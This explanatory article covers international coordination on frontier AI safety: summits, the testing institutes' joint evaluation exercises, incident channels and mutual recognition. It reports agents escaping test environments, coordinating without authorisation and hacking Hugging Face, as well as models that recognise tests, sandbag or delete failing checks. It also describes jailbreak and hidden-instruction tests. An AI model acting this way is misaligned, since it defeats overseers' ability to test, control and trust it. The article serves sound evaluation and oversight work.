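# International coordination on frontier AI safety: shared testing, incident reporting, joint commitments and the rights they should protect

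## What frontier AI coordination is and how it began

International coordination on frontier AI safety is the joint work of governments, AI companies and international bodies to manage the dangers of the most capable AI models. In the technical part of this work, institutes in several countries test the same model, or one country accepts another's test results as its own (mutual recognition). Another part resembles aviation safety, where operators report incidents to a designated body, but adds standing lines between governments for urgent warnings. The rest is diplomacy, in which companies and states make promises to one another, and some also want to agree on limits that rivals could check. Nearly all of this work began after November 2023, when the British government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park.

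### Frontier models and the borders they cross

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may not count now. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it. Its definition is also broader than most, covering specialised models, robots, and agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human intervention.

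If lawmakers define frontier AI by capability, somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. A threshold in computing power would be easier to administer, but it captures less than it once did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from refining models after their initial training and from giving them more computing power when they are used.

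Few organisations can build such models. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The builders include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, and Mistral in France. A United Nations panel estimates that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

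These companies' models are very large files of numbers called "weights", the connection strengths that training adjusts. A company can train a model in one country, run it on servers in a second and sell access almost everywhere. The government where the developer is based could demand an inspection before release, while governments where users live can fine the company or block the service, but often only after users have been harmed. They lose most of even that power when a model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and modify its weights, because nobody can recall the copies.

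The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments in July 2026, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 23 September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australia can punish an intrusion into its own systems, but it has much less say over how an American company contains its agents. A law that takes effect only when a company puts a model on sale would not have covered the July break-in, because those agents were still being tested.

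International coordination matters even though few countries are home to frontier developers. American law alone could reach most of these developers, and the EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. But relying on American law would make everyone else's safety depend on the US government, which has so far chosen restraint in regulating them. Tanner and colleagues explain that under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. American law also would not settle how Chinese models are governed.

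### What can go wrong

The risks fall roughly into misuse, loss of control and harm to people's rights.

Misuse means using a model to cause harm, for instance through fraud, a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues document that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The evidence on biological weapons is weaker. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a novice could succeed.

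Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. In the July break-in, agents left a test environment and organised without permission, and a serious loss of control would probably start in a similar way. The break-in does not refute the February judgement, because Bengio and colleagues' definition also requires that people have no clear path back to control.

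Harms to rights affect privacy, free expression, equality and access to a remedy, and they can occur even when a model works exactly as its owner intends. Sexual images generated of people without their consent are a well-documented example. Governments recognised human rights, fairness and privacy in the Bletchley Declaration, but the scientific literature on safety has since partly moved away from these concerns. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report leaves out bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on risks at the frontier.

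Researchers in rival countries describe these dangers in fairly similar terms. Qiao and colleagues consider the most pressing dangers to be crime, damage to the information people rely on, and attacks on critical systems. They think the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood, but for harms that would be hard to reverse, they want dangerous-capability tests before deployment and thresholds set in advance.

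### Promises, codes and treaties, and who applies them

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that no law enforces. President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed one at the White House on 29 September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent external auditor and set up a board committee to read the auditor's findings. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". If a signatory dropped its auditor next year, it would damage its reputation and might lose contracts, but no court would hear a case based on the accord alone. Voluntary commitments can later become law, however, and the signatories wrote that this might make sense for these steps over time.

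A code tied to a law is firmer, and the main example is the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. A company may refuse to sign it, but the duties in the AI Act bind the company either way, and signing gives it a recognised way to show that it complies. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, and reaches companies only through the laws those states then pass. By December 2026 no treaty limited what a developer could train or release. Governments have relied instead on joint declarations, which are voluntary commitments between states, with the practical advantage that companies can sign them too.

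The bodies involved also differ in what they can compel. AI safety institutes are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI, though their official names vary. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). These institutes typically work by agreement. CAISI arranged to test models before release with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. Under those agreements, if CAISI found something alarming, it could tell the company and the government but could not forbid the release. Regulators have more power. The European Commission, for example, can demand documents from a developer and fine it. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write down agreed methods, which matter once a regulator or a customer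 insists on them.

In practice these roles overlap. CAISI is part of the American standards agency. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the EU, which enforces the AI Act, as one of the ten members of the international network of institutes, now named NAAIMES.

Setting up an institution is also easier than building the capacity to use it. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found most relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. The assessment relied on public information, so it would have missed any testing that governments keep secret. However, an incident channel that outsiders cannot find is of limited use to a foreign partner.

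### From Bletchley to December 2026

For the first two years, international coordination followed the schedule of the summits, and safety became a lower priority, as their titles suggest. The Bletchley meeting was called the "AI Safety Summit", while later summits were called the "AI Action Summit" in Paris and the "AI Impact Summit" in Delhi. The network of institutes also dropped "safety" from its name, but the institutes continued to cooperate. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, traces this cooperation to an agreement between the American and British institutes to share evaluation datasets and run joint red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

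Coordination sped up after the incidents of summer 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders, none of them American or Chinese, asked for mandatory testing before deployment. Within days, the American and Chinese governments had agreed on their own channel for AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The White House told Berkowitz (2026) that a bilateral dialogue would meet by November, as reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. That month several governments and companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands. By the start of December, Anthropic was slowing its own development, as Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic slows its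 next AI as calls to pace AI converge*.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Park: governments single out risks at the frontier and commission the International AI Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues |
| April 2024 | The American and British institutes sign the first formal partnership of its kind | ITU |
| May 2024 | Seoul: companies make the Frontier AI Safety Commitments | Government of the Netherlands |
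| November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU found the network of institutes | UK AISI |
| February 2025 | Paris: France seats company leaders beside governments at the AI Action Summit | Tanner and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Delhi: India hosts the AI Impact Summit, soon after the second International AI Safety Report appears | Bengio and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Geneva: all 193 UN member states attend the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Tanner and colleagues |
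| 21 September 2026 | Twenty-two leaders issue the call for control of frontier models | President of the Republic of Finland |
| 23 September 2026 | The UN Security Council holds its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI | Center on International Cooperation |
| By 26 September 2026 | The United States and China agree to set up a channel for AI incidents | ABC News |
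| 29 September 2026 | President Trump and company leaders sign the voluntary White House accord | Rugaber and colleagues |
| 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies sign the Paris declaration | Government of the Netherlands |
| By 1 December 2026 | Anthropic delays training its next frontier model and asks Congress to consider a waiting period before much more capable models help build their successors | Linford |

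### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley wanted a shared account of the science to inform their decisions. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the resulting International AI Safety Report, and more than 100 experts contribute. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated an advisory panel, which comments on drafts but does not endorse any policy, and the writers decide on the final text. The nominating countries include China but not the United States, although many of the contributors work at American universities. The British institute helps run the secretariat, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI reviewed the text. The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, and the think tank BISI, in its own *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), counted 220 pages and 1,451 references.

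Its main conclusion about evidence is that governments face a dilemma, because AI capabilities grow quickly while evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for proof may leave people exposed. Bengio and colleagues also describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Tests miss the complexity of real tasks, and models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep what they know to themselves. The evidence is firmest for harms such as AI-generated media and software vulnerabilities. Evidence for dangers that depend on future capabilities comes from laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

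The assessment is subject to the problem it describes. It covers work published before December 2025, when agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. The UN panel summarised by Tanner and colleagues estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it grows three- to eightfold in a year, so the figure in a yearly assessment is well out of date before the next edition appears.

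This gives governments a reason to begin with tools that produce evidence, such as shared testing and incident reporting, because these are useful whatever researchers eventually find. How long governments can wait before agreeing on limits depends largely on whether they expect the first serious failure to be recoverable. A government that doesn't will want limits in place before the evidence is complete, instead of waiting to learn from incidents.

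### What coordination is for

The first aim is safety, including long-term stability. A shared test or warning line should catch dangers that one country would have missed, and it should still work after an election or during a trade dispute.

Coordination also has to respect fundamental rights and earn public trust, and it can do one without the other. People's trust in an overseer may not match how trustworthy it is. A secret test may be sound, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe the result. An incident report that helps engineers may contain someone's private conversations.

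The third aim is room for innovation. Repeating much the same test in ten countries costs a large developer money and may keep a small one out of the market. Rules that only the biggest companies can meet would entrench them. Governments differ in how they rank these aims. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations before the Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

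## Shared evaluation: how several countries test the same model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its developer can prevent it from doing. Institutes in different countries can share evaluations in four ways. They can agree on common methods and then each test whatever models they like. They can test in parallel, each running the same tasks on the same model and then comparing scores. They can form a joint team that runs one test and signs one report. Or they can exchange results, with one institute reading what another found without running the test itself.

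Parallel testing duplicates the most work, but it is the best way to find out whether a score depends on who ran the test. Exchanging results takes very little work, but the recipient has to trust the sender's methods. Mutual recognition by regulators is a separate, legal question.

Most of the public work comes from NAAIMES, the network of institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their exercises tend to mix the four forms. For example, one institute often runs the model while others translate the tasks and judge the answers.

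### How a joint test runs

The institutes first have to decide which version of the model to test and how to reach it. They can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, but they usually reach a closed one through a company's servers. Two institutes that name the same model may still not be testing quite the same thing. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that hosting companies may limit how much text a model can take in, or store its weights at lower precision, and that either can change the model's abilities.

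Next, the evaluators choose tasks. NAAIMES wants them to write down what they are trying to measure before they pick a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can't distinguish between the leading models if they all get nearly perfect scores. A high score may also only show that the model has already seen the answers, if they are on the internet.

The next step is elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, time and repeated attempts. NAAIMES advises evaluators to divide the tasks before they start: two to five for exploring by hand, roughly 70–80% of the rest for adjusting prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% for the reported score. This keeps them from fitting their prompts to the questions that determine the score. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and with a very large set of tasks the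 share used for adjustment can be much smaller.

If two institutes give a model identical prompts, their scores are easy to compare, but a badly chosen prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. NAAIMES's approach is to keep the scoring constant in every case but let prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. This seems right, provided each institute also reports how much effort it put into eliciting the model's capabilities.

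A program can score exact answers, but people or another language model have to grade open-ended ones. NAAIMES advises evaluators who use a model as a judge to compare a sample of its grades with human ones. Evaluators then review transcripts of what the tested model did, looking for broken tasks and for cheating, such as searching for the answers online or deleting a check it was failing. Finally, the institutes decide what to publish and who may see the rest.

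### Three institutes, one model

The network's first exercise was small but is still the clearest demonstration of why institutes get different results. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2024) describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama-3.1 405B on public benchmarks in October and November 2024. Their experts met weekly and documented their choices. They could compare scores on two of the benchmarks, a set of school maths problems and a reading test with some unanswerable questions.

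| Institute | Maths, % correct | Reading, F1 score | Prompting on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

(An F1 score combines how many of the model's answers were right with how many of the right answers it found.)

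The gap in maths scores came largely from differences in how the three teams ran the test. They exchanged code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their programs used different methods to extract answers from the model's text and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score for the same model rose by more than six points.

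The reading gap had another cause. The American team had spent extra time tuning its prompts, and its score was more than nine points higher than the British one. Neither score is a mistake. The American score is probably closer to what the model can do with carefully tuned prompts, and the British score to what it does with plain instructions.

The institutes could not have distinguished these cases using only the headline scores. They needed each other's code and logs, which is much more than governments normally hand over when they "share results".

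### Ten languages

The Americans also tested Llama in fourteen languages. It did best in English and much worse in Swahili and Yoruba, but the prompts contained worked examples only in English, so the test itself may have caused part of the gap. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom worked on this problem in the second exercise, which they presented in Paris in February 2025 in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Every member of the network except the United States took part.

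*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages from English to Telugu. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). Singapore ran the models, another language model judged the responses, and speakers of each language then judged them again.

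On average, people found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards in other languages were usually somewhat weaker than in English, and weakest against jailbreaks. Japan's team found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. There were exceptions, such as privacy, where both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

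Most of the differences in results between English and other languages came from what the models wrote, but some came from the annotators. In one case, the English and French responses to a question about disabling copyright enforcement were similar, but only the French annotator thought the detail was enough to act on. Canada's team found that a prompt about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything because the poem's Canadian copyright had expired. An institute that scored such tasks with another country's answer key would not be measuring what the test was meant to measure.

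The automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of the Japanese responses and 15% of the Telugu ones, most often because it accepted a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. The true disagreement may have been larger because, as Japan's team pointed out, annotators could see the judge's verdict while forming their own. The institutes separated the human and automated judgments in the next exercise.

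### Agents

By July 2025 the network had moved on to testing agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes a third exercise, which had two parts and the same nine participants. The models tested are now old, but the participants cared more about method than scores.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents worked through 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks were open requests to commit a crime. Others hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page the agent had to read. Others were innocent but easy to mishandle, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contains a password. The larger, closed-weight model passed about 46% of the tasks on average, and the smaller, open-weight one about 23%.

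Those figures combine unsafe behaviour with ordinary failures. An agent also failed if it refused or botched an innocent task, and roughly 30% of the innocent tasks in English ended in a failure of execution. Incompetence can also make an agent look safer. Both agents seemed better at resisting hidden instructions in Farsi than in English, but Canada's team found that they were worse at operating the tools in Farsi. The team expects them to become less safe in that language as they become more capable. It can therefore be hard to interpret a rising capability score or a steady safety score on its own, and Seah and colleagues recommend reporting results for each type of task separately.

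The British institute led the cybersecurity part, running the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) confirms the Office's role. Two open-weight models attempted puzzles in which an agent has to find a hidden string in a practice system, with 79 tasks from the Intercode benchmark and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The institutes agreed on baseline settings of ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) and a moderate temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Each institute then varied one setting at a time.

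Most of the variations mattered less than the participants had expected. The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. A higher temperature hurt one model and left the other largely unaffected. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, because the model that kept running out of tokens was mostly repeating itself. A more capable model might have made good use of the extra tokens, so Seah and colleagues advise testers to find the point of diminishing returns for a comparable model and set the limit beyond it.

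Some failures had little to do with the models' ability. The instructions for one puzzle named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. The tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the scores may well have been too low.

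Singapore has continued this line of work with South Korea in a two-country exercise on agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* covers leaks that occur during routine work, without any attacker.

### Reading a gap between two scores

Suppose two institutes run the same 200 tasks on the same model. The first records 104 passes (52%) and the second records 88 (44%). Is the eight-point difference a cause for concern?

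If the two runs were separate samples of tasks, the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, would be

√(0.52 × 0.48 / 200 + 0.44 × 0.56 / 200) ≈ 0.050, or 5 percentage points.

The gap is then about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 11% of the time, so most statisticians would not call it statistically significant.

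But the tasks were the same, so the institutes can compare the results task by task. Suppose the model passed 64 tasks in both tests and failed 72 in both. These 136 tasks don't help show which test was easier. Of the remaining 64, the model passed 40 only in the first test and 24 only in the second. If the tests were equally hard, those 64 should split about evenly, with a standard error on the difference of √(40 + 24) = 8 tasks. The actual difference is 16 tasks, or 2.0 standard errors, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 5% of the time. Comparing task by task therefore gives stronger evidence that the tests differ than comparing the overall scores.

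That still leaves the cause open, but allowing more attempts per task would be enough to produce the gap. For example, the model might always solve 68 of the tasks, never solve 32, and have a 20% chance per attempt on each of the remaining 100. The second institute allows one attempt, so it should expect 68 + 20 = 88 passes. The first allows two and counts a task as passed if either succeeds. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − 0.8² = 36%, so it should expect 68 + 36 = 104 passes, which accounts for the whole gap.

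Models often solve a task on some attempts and fail it on others. In the cybersecurity exercise, one model did so on 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks and the other on 39. A score such as 52% is therefore hard to interpret unless evaluators state how many attempts they allowed and how they combined the results, so NAAIMES tells them to report both.

The task-by-task record can also count against an explanation. With these numbers, if the extra attempt were the only difference, the model would pass about 29 tasks only in the first test and 13 only in the second. The institutes found 40 and 24, both higher than predicted, so they should also check whether their prompts or tools differed.

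### Testing before release

The joint exercises mostly used open-weight models that were already public. Testing before release is more useful for safety because the developer can still delay the model or add safeguards. But it depends on the developer's consent. The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported in 2024 that eight major developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British institute check their products before launch, but that the institute then had trouble getting access.

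After forming a partnership in April 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release. They looked at skills in biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published their findings on the Anthropic model that November and on o1 in December. On the Anthropic model they ran separate but complementary tests, so they were closer to dividing the work than to repeating each other's measurements. This let them test more things, but fewer of the results were independently checked.

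The two countries continue to cooperate in 2026, most visibly on testing methods. Their institutes have written a joint paper on how to analyse test logs, which NAAIMES cites in its guidance. The American institute did not take part in the network's second and third exercises, but participants in the third used its version of Cybench. It also still has agreements with five American developers, which give it a kind of access that most other members lack.

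Other members are building similar ties on a smaller scale. According to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, Canada's institute signed a $1 million partnership with its British counterpart in July 2025 to fund research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and has since signed a memorandum with the Canadian developer Cohere.

### From "safety" to "measurement"

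The network took its present name in December 2025, when it replaced "AI Safety Institutes" with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and its new focus was the science of testing. Adam Beaumont, then interim director of the British institute, defended this focus in a release from DSIT, Britain's technology ministry. He argued that developers build and deploy AI systems globally, so governments need a global approach to testing them. He said the network would help its partners find "rigorous, practical ways" of doing that.

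A test can be rigorous without bearing on any danger. In February 2026 the members agreed that evaluators should set clear objectives, make their work repeatable, report uncertainty and consider different languages. But UK AISI reported that they had not settled whether an evaluation should start from a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm.

Their first best-practice document, from July 2026, gives the objection some support. The network wrote it for independent evaluators, to support "trusted adoption" of AI. It covers automated tests that use existing benchmarks, mostly for capability. It leaves out tests of agents and safeguards, studies of whether a model helps people do harmful things, and the interpretation of results. The agents that attacked Hugging Face that month would have been largely outside its scope. The members plan further guidance,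 particularly on agents, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

On the other hand, much of safety testing is measurement. An institute that is bad at eliciting a model's capabilities will miss a dangerous one, whatever the network is called. The American government has also publicly backed the new programme. Its standards agency, NIST, announced the agreed practices in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. If a narrower focus helped to keep the Americans involved, dropping "safety" from the network's name was probably worth it, though the trade looks much worse if the guidance on agents never comes.

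Members have filled some of the gaps themselves. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) argues for testing the whole product, including its filters, tools and stored data. A model that invents historical facts may invent a refund policy when used as a customer-service chatbot, and may pay the wrong refund when used as an agent. Testers should therefore check whether an agent's actions match its account of them. But the results depend heavily on the setting, which makes them harder to compare across countries.

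France's institute advises evaluators with little money, computing power or access to ask first what decision a test will inform and which results would change it, and then to begin with light tests that show whether a deeper look is worthwhile. This advice matters to many governments. IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) reports that officials at the UN's 2026 meetings in Geneva repeatedly said they had no dependable way to evaluate the AI systems they were dealing with.

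### Models that recognise tests

A model sometimes behaves differently in a test than it would elsewhere, contrary to what these exercises assume. In the third exercise, an agent told to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number did so, but called the task a simulation and advised responsible use. In the English tests alone, participants counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. Unrealistic imitations of tools explain many of these cases, but apparently not all.

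Parallel testing offers little protection if a model recognises both institutes' tests. The institutes will get the same misleading score, and their agreement will make that score look more reliable. Transcripts help when a model writes that it suspects a test, but NAAIMES cautions that a model may notice a test without mentioning it, and researchers are still working out how to measure that.

Institutes can avoid all making the same mistake by each building their own realistic test environment. A model that recognizes one environment as a test may not recognize another, so a gap between its scores could be a clue that it behaves differently when it detects a test. Institutes could also run the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test. A difference in the results would show that the model reacts to those signs. If the results match, the model may still be reacting to signs that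 nobody noticed in the supposedly clean version.

### Unequal access and secret tests

Deeper access would help testers detect hidden behaviour, but few have it. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, argues that outside evaluators can usually only send a model questions and read its answers. It cites a warning from METR, an independent evaluator, that its preliminary test of OpenAI's o3 was "not robust to sandbagging" (deliberate underperformance) and that METR had limited information about the model. Developers have a legitimate reason for caution, because deeper access also creates more chances for someone to steal a model or tamper with it.

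Within the network, a member's access to models depends on whether frontier companies are based on its territory. Britain and the United States have such companies, and most other members do not. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) argues that both institutes would serve their own interests by sharing some categories of information with the other members, withholding others, and deciding the rest case by case. For a country such as Kenya, what they share may matter more than another joint exercise. Kenya can translate tasks and judge answers as well as anyone, but it can't rerun a test on an unreleased American model, so it depends on how much the Americans or the British share.

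Canada's institute argues in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry, ISED, that evaluators should be open by default about their purpose, method, settings, uncertainty and conflicts of interest. They should hold back material that would help an attacker, such as working jailbreaks or detailed questions about weapons. Under this approach, which the institute calls selective disclosure, the public gets enough to understand the result, trusted governments and institutes get more under controls, and the developer gets the detail it needs to fix the problem.

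The test questions are harder to handle because once they are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, which would make the scores much less meaningful. Canada's institute thinks that only withholding a large proportion of the questions would substantially reduce this risk, and that institutes like NAAIMES's members are well placed to keep the hidden part. But an institute that tests a closed model over the internet sends its secret questions to the developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers need to protect their models and evaluators need to protect their tests, and that current arrangements protect evaluators especially poorly.

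Sharing secret questions among ten institutes also creates ten places from which they can leak. A repository of results, such as the one planned in the Paris declaration, could avoid this by storing scores and methods without the questions, or each institute could write its own hidden tasks to a common specification. If two such tests gave matching results, leaked questions would be an unlikely explanation. But the institutes could no longer compare results task by task. An eight-point gap on 200 tasks would again be 1.6 standard errors, and nobody could tell whether the models had behaved differently or one set of questions was harder.

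## Common standards and mutual recognition: what coordination costs innovators and what it saves them

Even when two countries' institutes agree on a model's score, its developer may have to go through both tests, because a regulator usually needs a legal basis for treating a foreign result as its own. Governments can reduce this repetition through harmonisation, interoperability or mutual recognition. Under harmonisation, every country adopts the same rule, such as the same test with the same pass mark. Under interoperability, countries keep different rules but design them to fit together, so a developer can reuse much of its evidence. Under mutual recognition, a country accepts results from another country's testers as if its own had produced them.

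Harmonisation, mutual recognition and interoperability require governments to give up different things. A government that harmonises loses some control over its rules, while one that recognises foreign tests loses some control over testing. Interoperability requires governments to give up the least, but it probably also saves innovators the least, since every regulator still judges the evidence for itself. People often use these terms loosely. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025), for example, treats harmonisation and interoperability as much the same thing, a way to simplify a crowded field of rules.

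Two proposals for interoperability would save developers paperwork. The first involves safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends templates with modules that a developer could switch on or off for each jurisdiction. *Position* (2026) suggests a smaller step, a minimal machine-readable file on a system's risks that developers could reuse under different laws. Under either proposal, a regulator who distrusted the underlying tests could still order new ones.

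Mutual recognition can cover test results alone or extend to the rules themselves. The EU could accept a British laboratory's report on whether a model meets EU rules. Accepting Britain's own rules as being as good as the EU's would be a much bigger step, because any later change to Britain's rules would then affect what the EU accepts.

### How drug inspectors came to rely on each other

Before regulators can rely on each other's inspections, they need to assess whether their inspectorates are equivalent. For years, European and American regulators sent separate teams to inspect many of the same medicine factories. They signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but the part on medicines stalled because they never finished this assessment.

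The United States and the European Union tried again in the 2010s to recognise each other's inspections. In 2012 Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to rely on foreign inspectorates that it judged capable. From 2014 the FDA observed audits in which European inspectorates checked one another, then assessed them country by country. The two sides also arranged to exchange full inspection reports, including trade secrets. The new agreement took effect in November 2017, when the FDA recognised eight European authorities. It recognised the last of the 28 in July 2019, 21 years after the first agreement.

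The FDA can now read German inspectors' report on a factory in Germany instead of sending its own team, though it can still send one if it has concerns. The agreement covers only how companies manufacture medicines, so each side still decides whether a drug is safe and effective enough to sell. At first, the agreement left out vaccines and medicines made from blood plasma.

This was possible because the two sides had similar rules on good manufacturing and the legal power to use each other's inspections. They could see confidential reports and had watched each other's inspectors at work. The narrow scope and the right to reinspect also limited the risk to each side.

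Frontier AI meets few of these conditions so far. Factory inspectors check for departures from settled practice, but evaluators of AI models are still working out what good practice is. Early in 2026, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the American standards agency NIST, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Scores in the joint tests depended partly on prompting, so a regulator that accepts a pass from a foreign tester may be relying on prompts its own testers would have rejected.

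*AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), a Microsoft policy proposal from December, sets out conditions for mutual recognition that resemble those used in drug inspection. Governments would agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and would run joint exercises. They could then accept credible foreign assessments where requirements and methods are equivalent. Microsoft also wants governments to require testing before the most advanced models are released, so it would benefit if one test counted in several markets. That interest doesn't make the conditions wrong, and they are stricter than a company looking only for the easiest regulator would want.

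Part of the system needed for mutual recognition already exists for other products. Accreditation bodies check whether laboratories and certifiers are competent, and they accept one another's accreditations under the international ILAC and IAF arrangements. Qiao and colleagues count membership of either arrangement as a sign that a country is ready for cross-border cooperation on AI. Membership is a weak sign for frontier models. Accreditation can show that a laboratory follows a method competently, but people first have to agree on the method, and a government still has to accept the result.

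### The standards so far

Standards bodies have published a good deal on AI, but mostly on how an organisation should manage its systems, and less on how to test a frontier model.

The main global forum is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Its best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001 from 2023, is a management standard that covers who is responsible for what and how the organisation reviews its risks. Singapore has proposed another, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which would standardise ways of testing generative AI, including benchmarks and red-teaming, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). More than 35 national bodies, including the American, British and Chinese ones, attended the April 2026 meeting that considered it. Few other settings bring Chinese and American experts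 together to discuss the details of a test.

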